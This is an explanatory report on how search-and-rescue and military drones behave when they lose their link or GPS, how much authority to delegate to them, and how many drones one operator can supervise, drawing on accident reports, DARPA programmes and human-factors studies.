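To return home, a drone needs its current position and a stored home position. In 2021 a British police drone had neither. The pilot was searching a quarry at night when mist came in, and he pressed the return button because he could no longer tell which way the drone was facing. According to DroneDJ's *UK investigation reveals how police operator 'lost' a $7K Parrot drone* (2021), the drone had never received a GPS signal, so it had recorded no take-off point and the button did nothing. He pressed it five times in all. The link failed two minutes after his first attempt, and someone found the drone the next day in a playground more than three miles away.

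The stored home point can also be wrong. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes drones that took off before saving a new home point and headed for an earlier one, which could be several states away. The evidence comes from a search of online discussion threads, so it shows that owners reported the problem but not how common it is.

Sometimes the default fails to run. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link near Washington, DC. FlightGlobal reported that the drone should have returned to base, but a software fault sent it the other way, into restricted airspace. The operator regained control through another ground station.

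Even with good sensors, flying back without GPS used to be harder than flying out. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested small autonomous drones without GPS in a programme whose first phase ended in May 2017. *Threading the Needle* (2025) reports 303 runs, of which 49 reached the goal and only 23 made it back to the start. Navigation has improved since then, but a drone still begins its return with less battery and usually more drift than at takeoff.

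Holding still needs a position estimate as well. At Wallsend in northern England in December 2019, magnetic interference made a survey drone's compass disagree with its GPS. According to the AAIB accident report *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), the drone fell back to a mode that kept it level and at a constant height but let it drift with the wind. It hit the roof of a house 75 seconds later. The radio worked throughout and the drone would have responded to the control sticks, but the pilot kept pressing the return button, which that mode had disabled. A drone with working odometry can hold its position, but if it does so behind a ridge, it will probably use up its battery without regaining the link.

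Whether it is safe to land depends on what is below the drone. In November 2020, strong wind pushed a police drone out of its pilot's sight over Poole, on the south coast of England, and the link failed. The AAIB found that when the battery ran low, the drone began an automatic landing and hit the wall of a house. Under trees, a landing may wreck the aircraft and lose the pictures it has taken. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to send the drone to the nearest of several landing pads chosen beforehand. In *DesCert*, a drone that loses GPS uses only its inertial sensors to fly back to the last waypoint where it had a fix, and lands there. With the accelerometer bias from the earlier example, a minute of such flight would put it 36 metres off, so a drone aiming for a small clearing would land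 in the trees.

A drone that continues its mission can keep searching, but it acts on information that gets older by the minute. If the ground team finds the hiker and calls in a helicopter, drones 3 and 4 will keep flying in its path because nobody can tell them to leave. Some military drones also hold their course after losing the link. Jauns.lv's *Почему военные дроны могут резко изменить траекторию* ("Why military drones may suddenly change course") reports that Latvian experts described this feature after incidents in Finland, Estonia and Latvia. If such a drone has also lost its position, it may fly somewhere its operators didn't intend.

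For the valley, the choice depends largely on whether the operator expects the drone to lose contact. Drones 3 and 4 will lose contact at the ridge on every flight, so if their default were to return, they would never search the far side. A better order is to continue for twelve minutes, come back to the ridge to report, and go home if nobody answers. Drone 1, over the meadow by the trailhead, should stay in contact, so silence there suggests a fault and returning makes sense. When drone 4's position becomes too uncertain, it should also climb above the trees for a satellite fix before trying anything that depends on knowing where it is. If a jammer is blocking the satellite signals, climbing won't help, and the drone will have to retrace its route using the map it has built.

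### The valley search, decision by decision

The table shows one workable division of authority for the valley, though another rescue team could reasonably fill in some cells differently. "A few status messages" means short texts and, at best, a small still picture. Wherever the drone decides, it stays within limits that the operator set before take-off.

| Decision | Full video | A few status messages | No link |
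|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a path | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Reordering tasks | Drone, unless the operator objects | Drone, which then reports the change | Drone, among tasks it already has |
| Taking over a failed drone's area | Operator | Operator, with a yes or no | Drone, if the operator named it as backup and the agreed time has come |
| Leaving the search area | Operator | Operator, for one stated trip | Nobody, except on the agreed route home |
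| Descending near people | Operator | Operator, if a still picture arrives; otherwise nobody | Nobody |
| Aborting | Operator or drone | Operator or drone | Drone, on low battery, a fault or a deadline |

Choosing a path is easy to delegate, because a drone has to avoid a branch faster than anyone could answer a question. Letting it reorder tasks is more open to dispute. The operator may have good reasons for wanting the stream bed searched first, and changing the order could waste ten minutes. But she can reverse the change once she hears of it, and approving every change by text message would leave her little time for anything else.

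Reassigning a failed drone's search area is harder, because a silent drone may not have failed. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), software removes a drone from the team when its heartbeat signal stops and divides its area among the others. That rule is sensible over open ground with good radio, but in the valley Drone 4 goes quiet whenever rock blocks its signal. If Drone 3 takes over the gully after a few seconds of silence, two aircraft may end up in the same narrow space, each planning as if it were alone. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats dropouts as normal and proposes that drones estimate the state of teammates they can't hear, though these estimates become less useful the longer the silence lasts.

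The operator can avoid most of this problem with a timetable. Drone 4 must leave the gully by 14:30, even if it is working perfectly, and its backup, Drone 3, may not enter before 14:35. The two aircraft then need only their clocks to stay apart. This fails if Drone 4 is still flying but cannot find its way out, so the operator should also give the drones different heights.

She might also regret a strict boundary if Drone 4 photographs fresh bootprints that cross the edge of the search area. The drone should bring the picture back rather than follow them, because she drew the edge for reasons it may have no data on, such as a power line or another team's helicopter. If she expects tracks in a certain direction, she can approve an extra strip of ground before take-off.

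Descending near people is the most contested decision. A closer look could confirm that a warm shape is the missing hiker, but the rotors can injure someone, and their wind can knock an injured person off balance on a steep slope. Approving the descent from one line of text would mean trusting the label that the descent is supposed to check. A still picture helps a good deal, and a 60-kilobyte photograph takes three seconds to send at 20 kilobytes per second, the rate expected beyond line of sight in the 1997 army design document. With no link at all, descending does little for the hiker because nobody will receive the result. The drone does more good by flying to the ridge and reporting what it has seen. The height limit also has to override the drone's other automatic behaviour. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions*, for example, a drone that detects rain flies lower and slower by itself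 to keep its pictures usable.

Either the operator or the drone can abort while they are in contact, but only the drone can once they lose contact. The operator can then recall the drone only through a deadline she set beforehand. For example, if a helicopter might arrive at 15:00, she has to tell drones 3 and 4 before they leave when they must be out of the valley.

### CODE, a military test of the same idea

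DARPA tested much of this arrangement in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, which ended in 2019. It developed software for existing military drones so that one mission commander could direct a group of them with little or no radio contact. DARPA's *CODE* page describes a plan in which the aircraft would recommend joint actions and the commander would approve or reject them.

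A prototype display made this practical. The commander could circle some aircraft on the screen, say "This is Group 1", then circle part of the map and order the group to search it. The software split the area among those aircraft and gave their old tasks to the rest of the team. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), it then either carried out the new plan or waited for approval, depending on rules set before the mission. These rules served the same purpose as the table above, and the commander had to decide in advance which plans the team could carry out without approval.

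Raytheon and Lockheed Martin flew early versions of CODE on the RQ-23 Tigershark drone, where it controlled direction, height, speed and sensors. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes these flights mainly as tests of the infrastructure. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

The harder tests, a three-week series reported in November 2018, took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where up to six real aircraft flew alongside as many as 24 virtual ones. A commander gave them objectives and supervised at first, but they then lost communications and GPS for extended periods while searching for planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and continued without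 live direction. The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft over four runs, again without communications or GPS. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft could share information and change their plan together, according to DARPA's *In the Sky and on the Ground* (2019). Some of the targets were to be attacked, which raises questions about authority that don't arise when drones only search.

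These accounts are good evidence that the software ran on real aircraft and that they kept pursuing their objectives after contact failed, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked. DARPA calls the runs successful but doesn't report a success rate or how often the aircraft made a choice the commander would have rejected. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft they stood in for, and the threats were virtual. A "mission team" in the operations centre followed the demonstration, so the accounts don't show one person managing alone.

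They also contain no measure of the commander's workload or situation awareness. It would have been especially useful to know how long the commander took, once contact returned, to understand what the aircraft had done. No later paper on CODE seems to fill this gap, and Grosvenor and colleagues still cite DARPA's 2019 announcement when they discuss the programme in 2026.

### Guardrails for a drone that interprets clues

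The CODE commander could write rules for a limited set of behaviours, but a search drone may find things that nobody listed beforehand, such as a bicycle between two rocks or a hat in a lake. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, propose letting a large language model interpret such finds while other software limits how the drones may respond. In their example of why limits are necessary, the model had a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and a description of a missing cyclist on a red one. When asked twice whether the bicycle mattered, it answered yes once and no once.

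Their system, called CAIRN, assigns a probability to each of five search strategies: searching a region, trails, shelters, waterways, or along the contours of the land. A clue raises the probability of the strategy it supports by this rule:

new probability = (1 + γ) × old probability ÷ (1 + γ × old probability)

Here γ is the strength of the clue, which combines how relevant the clue seems with the software's confidence about what the object is and what it means. A red hat in a lake, matching the missing child's clothes, scores 0.8. If the region search stands at 65 per cent and the waterways search at 12, as in one of the paper's examples, the hat raises the waterways search to about 20 per cent and lowers the region search to 59. The waterways search would need three clues of that strength in total to overtake the region search.

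The probabilities also determine when a drone needs a person's approval. If one strategy clearly leads, as it still does here, a drone may act within it or switch to it, but needs approval to leave it for another. If several are close, the drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. A drone therefore gets more freedom when it is less clear which strategy is best. That makes sense if the strategies really are about equally good, since a wrong choice then does little harm, but less sense if the probabilities are close only because the software has very little information about this hiker.

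Other checks run before a drone acts. It can take a quick action without asking, such as a two-minute detour to look at something red in a tree. If the action would take longer, the drone saves the picture and location for a person or the team's planner to consider. The threshold between the two matters. In one simulated search, a drone inspected an object without asking, although the inspection was estimated to take ten minutes, a large share of a flight when the team's actual aircraft stay up for 40 to 60 minutes. Three more language-model agents review each plan for safety, ethical and legal problems, and they refer it to the operator if they can't agree. A separate safety envelope sets limits on height, range, boundaries and battery use, whatever the language model recommends.

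Human oversight has two phases. Before an action, the operator decides on anything the software has flagged as uncertain, costly or ethically difficult. During the flight, she watches what the drones are doing, can look up the reasons for a decision, and can intervene. Both phases need a radio link. In the deployment that Cleland-Huang and colleagues planned, a local planner would run on each drone, but the language model and the strategy probabilities would stay on the ground station. Behind the ridge, Drone 4 would lose contact with the operator and with most of the software that determines when to ask her. If the envelope ran on board, it could still protect the drone.

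So far the published evidence for CAIRN comes from a simplified simulation. The team combined seven lost-person profiles, 20 clues and three locations, and reported that the system behaved as expected. In the search they describe in detail, seven simulated drones found a child by a lake after a person approved the switch to searching the water. The simulation left out take-off and collision avoidance, and the team set many of the probabilities by their own judgement. They didn't report a success rate or a comparison with an ordinary grid search. With GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, each of the five reasoning stages took 30 to 45 seconds, for a total of roughly two and a half to four minutes per clue. A newer model might be faster, but that wouldn't be evidence that the guardrails stop bad decisions. The team aimed to have the system on real drones by autumn 2025.

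### When the link comes back

A returning link may last only a few seconds, so the drone should first send its position, the uncertainty in that position, the time since its last fix, its battery level and any faults. The same short message should include any possible sighting of the hiker, because the ground team can act on it at once but needs to know how far off the coordinates may be. The drone should then send the changes it has made to its plan and the ground it has covered, followed by still pictures. Video has to wait because ten minutes of it at an ordinary 2 megabits per second comes to 150 megabytes, which would take about two hours to send at 20 kilobytes per second.

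The system also needs a rule for when the link counts as restored. *DesCert* requires five seconds of unbroken contact, and after three dropouts it treats the link as unreliable and sends the drone home. The three-dropout limit protects against a failing radio, but it would end the search unnecessarily at the ridge, where the signal cuts in and out on every crossing.

Control can also pass abruptly from the pilot to the software when a failed system recovers. The manufacturer of the Wallsend drone told investigators that the automatic flight modes would have come back if the compass error had cleared. A pilot steering by hand at that moment would need to know immediately that the software was flying again.

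By the time contact returns, the operator and the drone may have changed the plan in different ways. There seems to be little published research on how to merge such plans. Records of what happened are easier to merge than orders, because they can usually just be combined. If Drone 4 covered a strip while out of contact, the operator can mark it as covered on her map, but she should allow for position error along its edges. Orders may conflict, because both sides may have assigned the same drone to different places, or two drones to the same place.

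Always following the newest order can go badly wrong. Suppose Drone 4 finds a glove in the lower gully at 14:08 and begins searching around it. At 14:10 the operator, who doesn't know about the glove, orders the drone to the upper gully. Her order would override a plan based on newer information. Numbered plans, like the contracts of Grosvenor and colleagues, could prevent this. Each order would carry the number of the plan it was meant to change. If Drone 4 has moved from plan 6 to plan 7, it sends an order written for plan 6 back to the operator with the picture of the glove, and she confirms or changes the order. Commands to stop or stay clear should skip this check, because delaying them could be dangerous.

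Old orders can do harm even when the plans don't conflict. If a radio stores undelivered commands and passes them on when contact returns, an order to descend that the operator sent at 14:05 might reach the drone at 14:20, after the ground team has walked into the clearing below. An expiry time on each order prevents this. The home point should expire too, since the operator may have moved the landing site while the drone was away.

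The drone should also keep a full log of its actions and the reasons its software recorded for them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with drone swarms in emergencies, raises the question of whether such logs are for debugging, training, reviewing incidents or use as evidence. The purpose affects what the drone should save. An engineer may need motor data, while investigators looking into why a search missed a hiker would need to know which strips the drone skipped and who allowed it to.

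### How much to delegate

The case for wide delegation starts with the time it takes to consult the operator. Suppose Drone 3 is 1.2 kilometres beyond the ridge and flies at 10 metres per second. Flying back for an answer takes two minutes each way, and the operator needs another minute to look at the picture. Those five minutes use a fifth of a 25-minute battery. If the drone returns for three decisions, it spends more of its flight consulting her than searching. An operator who forbids it to act alone on anything important therefore gains little by sending it over the ridge.

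The case for narrow delegation is that nobody can catch the drone's mistakes while it is out of contact. An operator with video can dismiss a warm rock mistaken for a person in a few seconds, but beyond the ridge the drone may circle the rock until its battery runs low. Later decisions also build on earlier ones, so one wrong interpretation can redirect the rest of the flight. Cleland-Huang and colleagues got opposite answers about the same bicycle from one language model, and a drone out of contact would have acted on whichever answer it got.

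A higher rate of completed missions doesn't settle the matter either. In simulations by Grosvenor and colleagues, further training increased the share of runs in which at least half the aircraft reached the objective, from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. This compares two stages of training rather than wide and narrow delegation, but it shows how software can get better at its mission while getting worse at something else the operator cares about. Their planner treated the distance between aircraft as one factor to weigh against others, and they propose making a minimum distance a hard limit that independent software checks.

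For decisions whose harm is mostly lost time, a rough comparison helps. The operator should delegate if

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake < cost of asking

If a drone reorders its tasks badly one time in five and each bad choice wastes six minutes, letting it act alone wastes 1.2 minutes on average, while the trip to the ridge takes five. So she should let it choose. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to reverse the answer. The same calculation doesn't work for descending near people, because no number of minutes saved makes up for injuring someone. The drone should therefore have wide freedom to make some decisions and little freedom to make others on the same flight, as in the table.

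Drones should have little freedom over some decisions even when a mistake looks minor. If a drone skips part of a strip and records it as searched, nothing seems to go wrong, but people might never go back to check the part it missed. The operator can let a drone choose the order of its strips but forbid it to mark one as complete unless its pictures cover the whole width and it knew its position accurately enough when it took them.

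None of the work described here compared flights of the same mission under wide and narrow permissions, so the right balance for a real search is still a matter of judgement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also raises the question of who sets the thresholds at which a swarm's autonomy changes. At the trailhead, the operator can choose deadlines and backups, but the manufacturer may have fixed how long a drone waits before it treats the link as lost, or the confidence score its software requires before it labels a warm shape as a person. A rescue service needs to find out before the flight which of these settings it can change.

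## How many drones can one person supervise?

The rules the valley operator set before take-off spare her many decisions, but she still has to check each of her four drones, and every extra one would take some of her attention. Early simulations gave no single limit. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites experiments in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground robots, with varying degrees of autonomy. Engineers have tried to replace that range with a formula for fan-out, the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise with acceptable performance.

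### Neglect time and interaction time

The simplest version of the formula uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to see what is wrong, decide what to do and give the command.

Suppose NT is 10 minutes and IT is 1 minute. The operator spends a minute on the first drone and leaves it. She has ten minutes before it needs her again, which is enough to spend a minute on each of ten others. Then she returns to the first and starts another round. She can therefore supervise 11 drones, the ten plus the one she started with:

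fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Olsen and Goodrich proposed this formula in 2003 for ground robots. It is meant as an upper limit, because the operator in the example never rests, never picks the wrong drone and never has two drones needing her at once. The drones must also be alike, so that one pair of times describes them all, and independent, so that a problem with one makes no extra work on another.

Neglect time depends on what the operator will accept as well as on the drone. In the earlier drift example, Drone 2's position error grew by 6 metres a minute. If the operator can tolerate an error of 60 metres, she can leave the drone alone for ten minutes. If she can tolerate only 30, she has to check it after five, and the fan-out drops from 11 to 6 with no change to the aircraft. Drone 4 may spend 20 minutes out of reach behind the ridge, but only the minutes in which it is still searching properly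 count as neglect time.

### Time spent waiting

Real drones often need help when the operator isn't ready to give it. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT has two parts. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention, for instance when it has finished its strip and is hovering over the same tree. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, in minutes.

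| Assumptions | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Each drone waits 1.5 minutes for attention | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| The same waits, and drift forces a check every 5 minutes | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

With the last set of numbers, the valley operator has one drone too many. Suppose that half a minute of the wait is queueing and the other minute passes before she notices that a drone needs her. An alarm that eliminated that minute would raise the fan-out to 4.3, enough for her fourth drone. A faster control panel that halved the interaction time, and therefore the queueing time, would raise it only to 3.9. So the best improvement depends on how the time is spent, which she can't tell from a single fan-out figure.

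Switching between drones also takes time. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, operators of larger fleets have to alternate between individual drones and the whole mission, which can raise their workload and weaken their awareness. Cummings and Mitchell count the time an operator needs to understand a newly selected drone's situation as part of the interaction, because mouse clicks show only when she selected the drone.

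Queues also explain why an operator's performance suffers well before she is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell report that several earlier studies found significantly worse performance once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the first example, each drone needs one minute of her time in every 11, so seven drones keep her busy 64 per cent of the time and eight keep her busy 73 per cent. A 70 per cent limit would therefore cut the fan-out from 11 to seven, even without allowing for inattention.

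The simplest textbook model of a queue shows how quickly the waits can grow. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, then

average wait in the queue = IT × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

With an interaction time of one minute, a drone waits an average of one minute when the operator is busy half the time, 2.3 minutes at 70 per cent and nine minutes at 90 per cent. Waits are somewhat shorter in a small fleet, because a drone that is already waiting can't send a second request. But a supervisor also needs spare time to look ahead and to spot a drone that has a problem but hasn't raised an alarm. The wait doesn't jump suddenly at 70 per cent in the model, so that figure is best treated as a rule of thumb from particular laboratory tasks.

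### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction in a simulation called MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees, each supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. Participants changed the plans when targets or threats changed, and answered occasional questions from a simulated superior. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

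The experimenters varied how much help the software gave with the schedule. Three people used each version:

- a table of text listing targets, times and the next expected action;
- a coloured timeline showing the same information;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

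The software logged how long drones waited. If a drone had a problem while the participant was working on another, the wait counted as queueing. If the participant was doing nothing, the experimenters assumed she hadn't noticed the problem. The unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, and the queueing waits averaged 35. In the unnoticed cases, the participant typically forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

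Cummings and Mitchell then put the times from the harder session into both formulas. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the software. The smallest drop, 36 per cent, came with management by exception, where the software took over arming and firing but participants still had to notice when a route or schedule needed changing.

Unexpectedly, users of the version that gave suggestions became so absorbed in smoothing out predicted busy periods that they lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. Problems then accumulated late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

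The capacity estimate does not account for a drawback of management by exception. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the experiment, found that management by exception did best on several measures but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. A buyer who looked only for the highest number of drones per person could have chosen the system that made this serious error more likely.

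The 67 per cent is the difference between two calculations. Every participant had four drones throughout, so the study didn't measure a two-thirds fall in anyone's capacity. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is also weak, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The harder session had a clearer effect, as more replanning led to longer queues and longer unnoticed waits. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so a four-minute lapse in MAUVE doesn't correspond to four minutes in a real flight.

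### Checking the formulas against people

A better test of fan-out is to give the same people different numbers of robots and see where performance stops improving. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested 12 people with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated ground robots. The robots had eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze before it blew up, destroying any robot still inside. Whenever a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying the object on video.

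The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they tended to reach objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams. The score, objects collected minus robots lost, was highest with four to six robots. The best team size depends on what a robot is worth. Someone with cheap robots and valuable objects might accept the losses and use six, while a rescue service with four expensive drones would probably use fewer.

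Neither formula reliably predicted the range of four to six. The version without waiting gave a higher answer when Crandall and Cummings measured participants with more robots, because neglect time increased with team size. Participants with two robots kept adjusting their routes, so they rarely left one alone for long, while those with eight let each robot run until it reached its goal. Participants spent about the same time on each interaction regardless of team size, but they got worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew.

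The version with waiting gave steadier answers, but they were too low for a formula meant to set an upper limit. One likely reason is that it counts some time twice. If Drone 2 waits while the operator spends a minute on Drone 1, that minute counts as both interaction time for Drone 1 and waiting time for Drone 2, although she spent it only once. A wait that the operator doesn't notice is different, because that time is actually lost. The formula helps show how much delay and inattention can matter, but a manager shouldn't use it to set staffing levels unless trials with about the intended number of drones give similar results.

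### One commander and a hundred robots

A fan-out of three to six is hard to reconcile with the field trials of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held its last exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Teams sent small air and ground robots into a mock town to gather clues, find a high-value target and secure it. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the "swarm commanders" of a team led by Raytheon BBN and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. All three are from organisations that helped build the system.

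Before a mission, the team assembled a plan from "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, and refined it in simulation. The commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset, then launched the plan, or one phase of it, with a single action instead of giving each robot separate orders. Software could pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own path. On 16 November, the opening plan for 91 robots contained only eight tactics, so for much of the time the commander was attending to a handful of jobs rather than to each machine. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small changes to it.

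The headline numbers also count different things. The table separates the robots that stood ready from those that the commanders used.

| Shift | Real robots ready | Virtual robots added | Different robots used | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 | 0 | 74 | 1 |
| 16 November, after that | 91 | 30 | 103 | 1 |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 | 50 | 110 | 2 |

These are totals over a period, and the number of robots active at any one moment was often much lower. In the first 35 minutes of 16 November, that number can't have exceeded 74, and it fell steeply soon after the launch as simulated enemy devices disabled robots and the aerial drones had to return every 10 to 20 minutes for new batteries. On 17 November one commander had more than 100 robots working at the same time, but all were virtual because the radio network for the real ones kept failing. Adams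 and colleagues therefore show that one person can task about a hundred robots in a shift, but not that one person can supervise a hundred real ones at once.

The commander also had a good deal of help. Safety spotters stood in the field, and other team members changed batteries and looked after the hardware. Someone ran the software that passed orders to the robots, and a team leader could tell the commander which plan or tactic to start. An experimenter relayed messages, and another person walked through the launch area with a device that revived "disabled" drones. Adams and colleagues describe these roles but don't give a crew size. Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week.

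To measure workload, the team recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into a score out of 100 every five seconds, and 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 per cent of usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level. Because of rain, four of those shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots.

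Workload was sometimes well above the average. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, 16 per cent of the workload scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest period of overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active, disabled or in need of batteries. Similar problems with situation awareness were the main cause of waits in MAUVE. Adams and colleagues didn't measure how long robots waited unnoticed, so their data can't show whether these problems also caused waits at Fort Campbell.

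The workload scores also lack eye-tracking data, a serious omission for a job that consists largely of looking. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated the visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. Stress pushed some scores up by raising the heart rate, and the noise meter malfunctioned in every shift. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 47 for the calculated scores. Both suggest a bearable load for two experts, but neither is precise enough for the difference between 3 per cent and, say, 8 to mean much.

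The workload followed the number of faults more closely than the number of robots. The longest overload of the exercise, four and a quarter minutes, came on 17 November while the network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 virtual robots. Half an hour later, the same commander was supervising more than 100 virtual robots, and the workload scores stayed mostly normal. But virtual robots never blocked one another and always carried out their orders. When the team switched back to real drones in strong wind, some began to fall, and the commander couldn't order them home until position data returned.

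In another difficult moment, the software that assigned robots to tasks mixed real drones with virtual ones. One commander had to pick out virtual drones individually, knowing that a wrong choice could launch a real one near the safety crew, and described feeling "red lined". Selecting drones one at a time removed the advantage of issuing tactics to groups.

The exercise was easier than the valley search in two important ways. Outdoors, the robots had GPS, so the commander didn't have to keep correcting drift. Printed square codes stood in for people, bombs and clues, and a robot that read one could look up what it meant, so nobody had to decide whether a warm shape was a hiker or a rock. Adams and colleagues expect that less certain recognition could increase the commander's workload. They expect that live video could too, but they had largely given up on it outdoors because the pictures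 were poor and the links unreliable.

The second OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, reported that one user controlled even more robots in the November 2021 exercise, 174 in total, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). This is a company's account of its own system. Like the Raytheon team's figures, it is evidence of how many robots one person can task through group commands, but little evidence of how many individual problems that person could handle.

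### When the number changes during a flight

The fan-out formulas treat the number of drones as fixed, but the number the valley operator supervises changes whenever a drone crosses the ridge or lands for a battery. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked whether such changes affect workload beyond the effect of the number itself. They ran two online studies with a total of 34 participants. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips in which coloured drones flew across the screen and one vanished. After each clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

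In the first study, 16 people watched clips of between four and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. After a decrease, people tended to rate the workload at least as high as when the number had not changed. For example, ten drones felt harder after a clip of 12 than after another clip of ten. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". Increases had the opposite effect, as if people had eased into the larger number. Neither kind of change made much difference to how often people named the right colour.

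The second study tested 18 people with changes of four to 16 drones. The ratings followed the same pattern after changes of four, but the pattern faded with larger changes. Accuracy, however, began to fall after large increases and rise after large reductions. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change acts as a mental reset, and that designers could use one deliberately to clear leftover workload. That would be risky for increases, because people were less accurate just after a large group of drones appeared.

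The residue may also arise because people who rate one clip straight after another stay close to their last answer. Someone who has just given 12 drones a 5 might give ten drones a 5 as well, and someone who has just given eight drones a 3 might stay near 3. This habit would produce both the residue and the easing-in without any lasting mental effort, and it would have less effect when the numbers of drones were obviously different. Some participants described lingering strain after a reduction, which supports the original explanation, but seven-second clips can't show which explanation is right.

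Hunt and colleagues say that the task covers only monitoring, much of which software can do. A real system would normally raise an alarm when a drone disappeared, and the operator would decide what to do about it. When Drone 3 drops out behind the ridge, the valley operator may have more to think about, because she has to remember its deadline and its route home. The study is a reason not to assume that she recovers as soon as a drone leaves her screen, but it doesn't give a recovery time.

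### What "drones per operator" leaves out

The three experiments and the OFFSET trials produced very different numbers largely because their tasks differed. An operator can launch a survey of eight buildings with one decision, however many drones carry it out, but has to judge eight unclear thermal pictures one at a time. One person can therefore supervise a much larger fleet if the drones mostly fly and photograph than if she has to keep interpreting their images.

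The failure rate can change the answer just as much. Suppose 100 drones each need unplanned help once every ten hours, for two minutes each time. That is 20 minutes of work an hour, which leaves one person plenty of time to watch. If each drone needs help once an hour, the work rises to 200 minutes an hour, more than three people could do without a break. The drones and the mission may look the same in a 20-minute demonstration, so a short, successful flight is weak evidence for a higher ratio of drones to people.

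Drones can also get in each other's way, which adds to the operator's work. Four drones form six pairs that might interfere with each other, 11 form 55, and 100 form 4,950. Most pairs never meet, but all the drones start from the same place. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how crowding in the launch zone blocked robots from carrying out their tasks, and how the commander had to resolve some of the blockages manually on busy shifts. Some tasks also require constant coordination. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, where the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep it straight. The effort can then grow faster than the number of robots, and the fan-out formula no longer applies.

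A shared cause can make several drones need help at the same time, even if they never come near each other. If a jammer blocks GPS for 11 drones at once, all of them may soon need a position check. At a minute each, the last one waits ten minutes. At Drone 2's rate of drift, that wait adds 60 metres to its position error. The operator might have managed the same 11 checks comfortably if they had come one at a time. For GPS-denied flight, the number of drones she can safely handle when they all need help at once matters more than the number she can handle under normal conditions.

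The size of the support crew also limits how many drones can fly. Keeping 81 aerial drones in the air on 15-minute batteries would take more than five battery changes a minute, and the commander can't do any of them. If ten people on the ground keep 100 drones flying for one commander, the organisation needs 11 people for every 100 drones. A rescue service with two volunteers at the trailhead needs to know that ratio before it buys more aircraft, and to check how many drones the law allows one person to fly.

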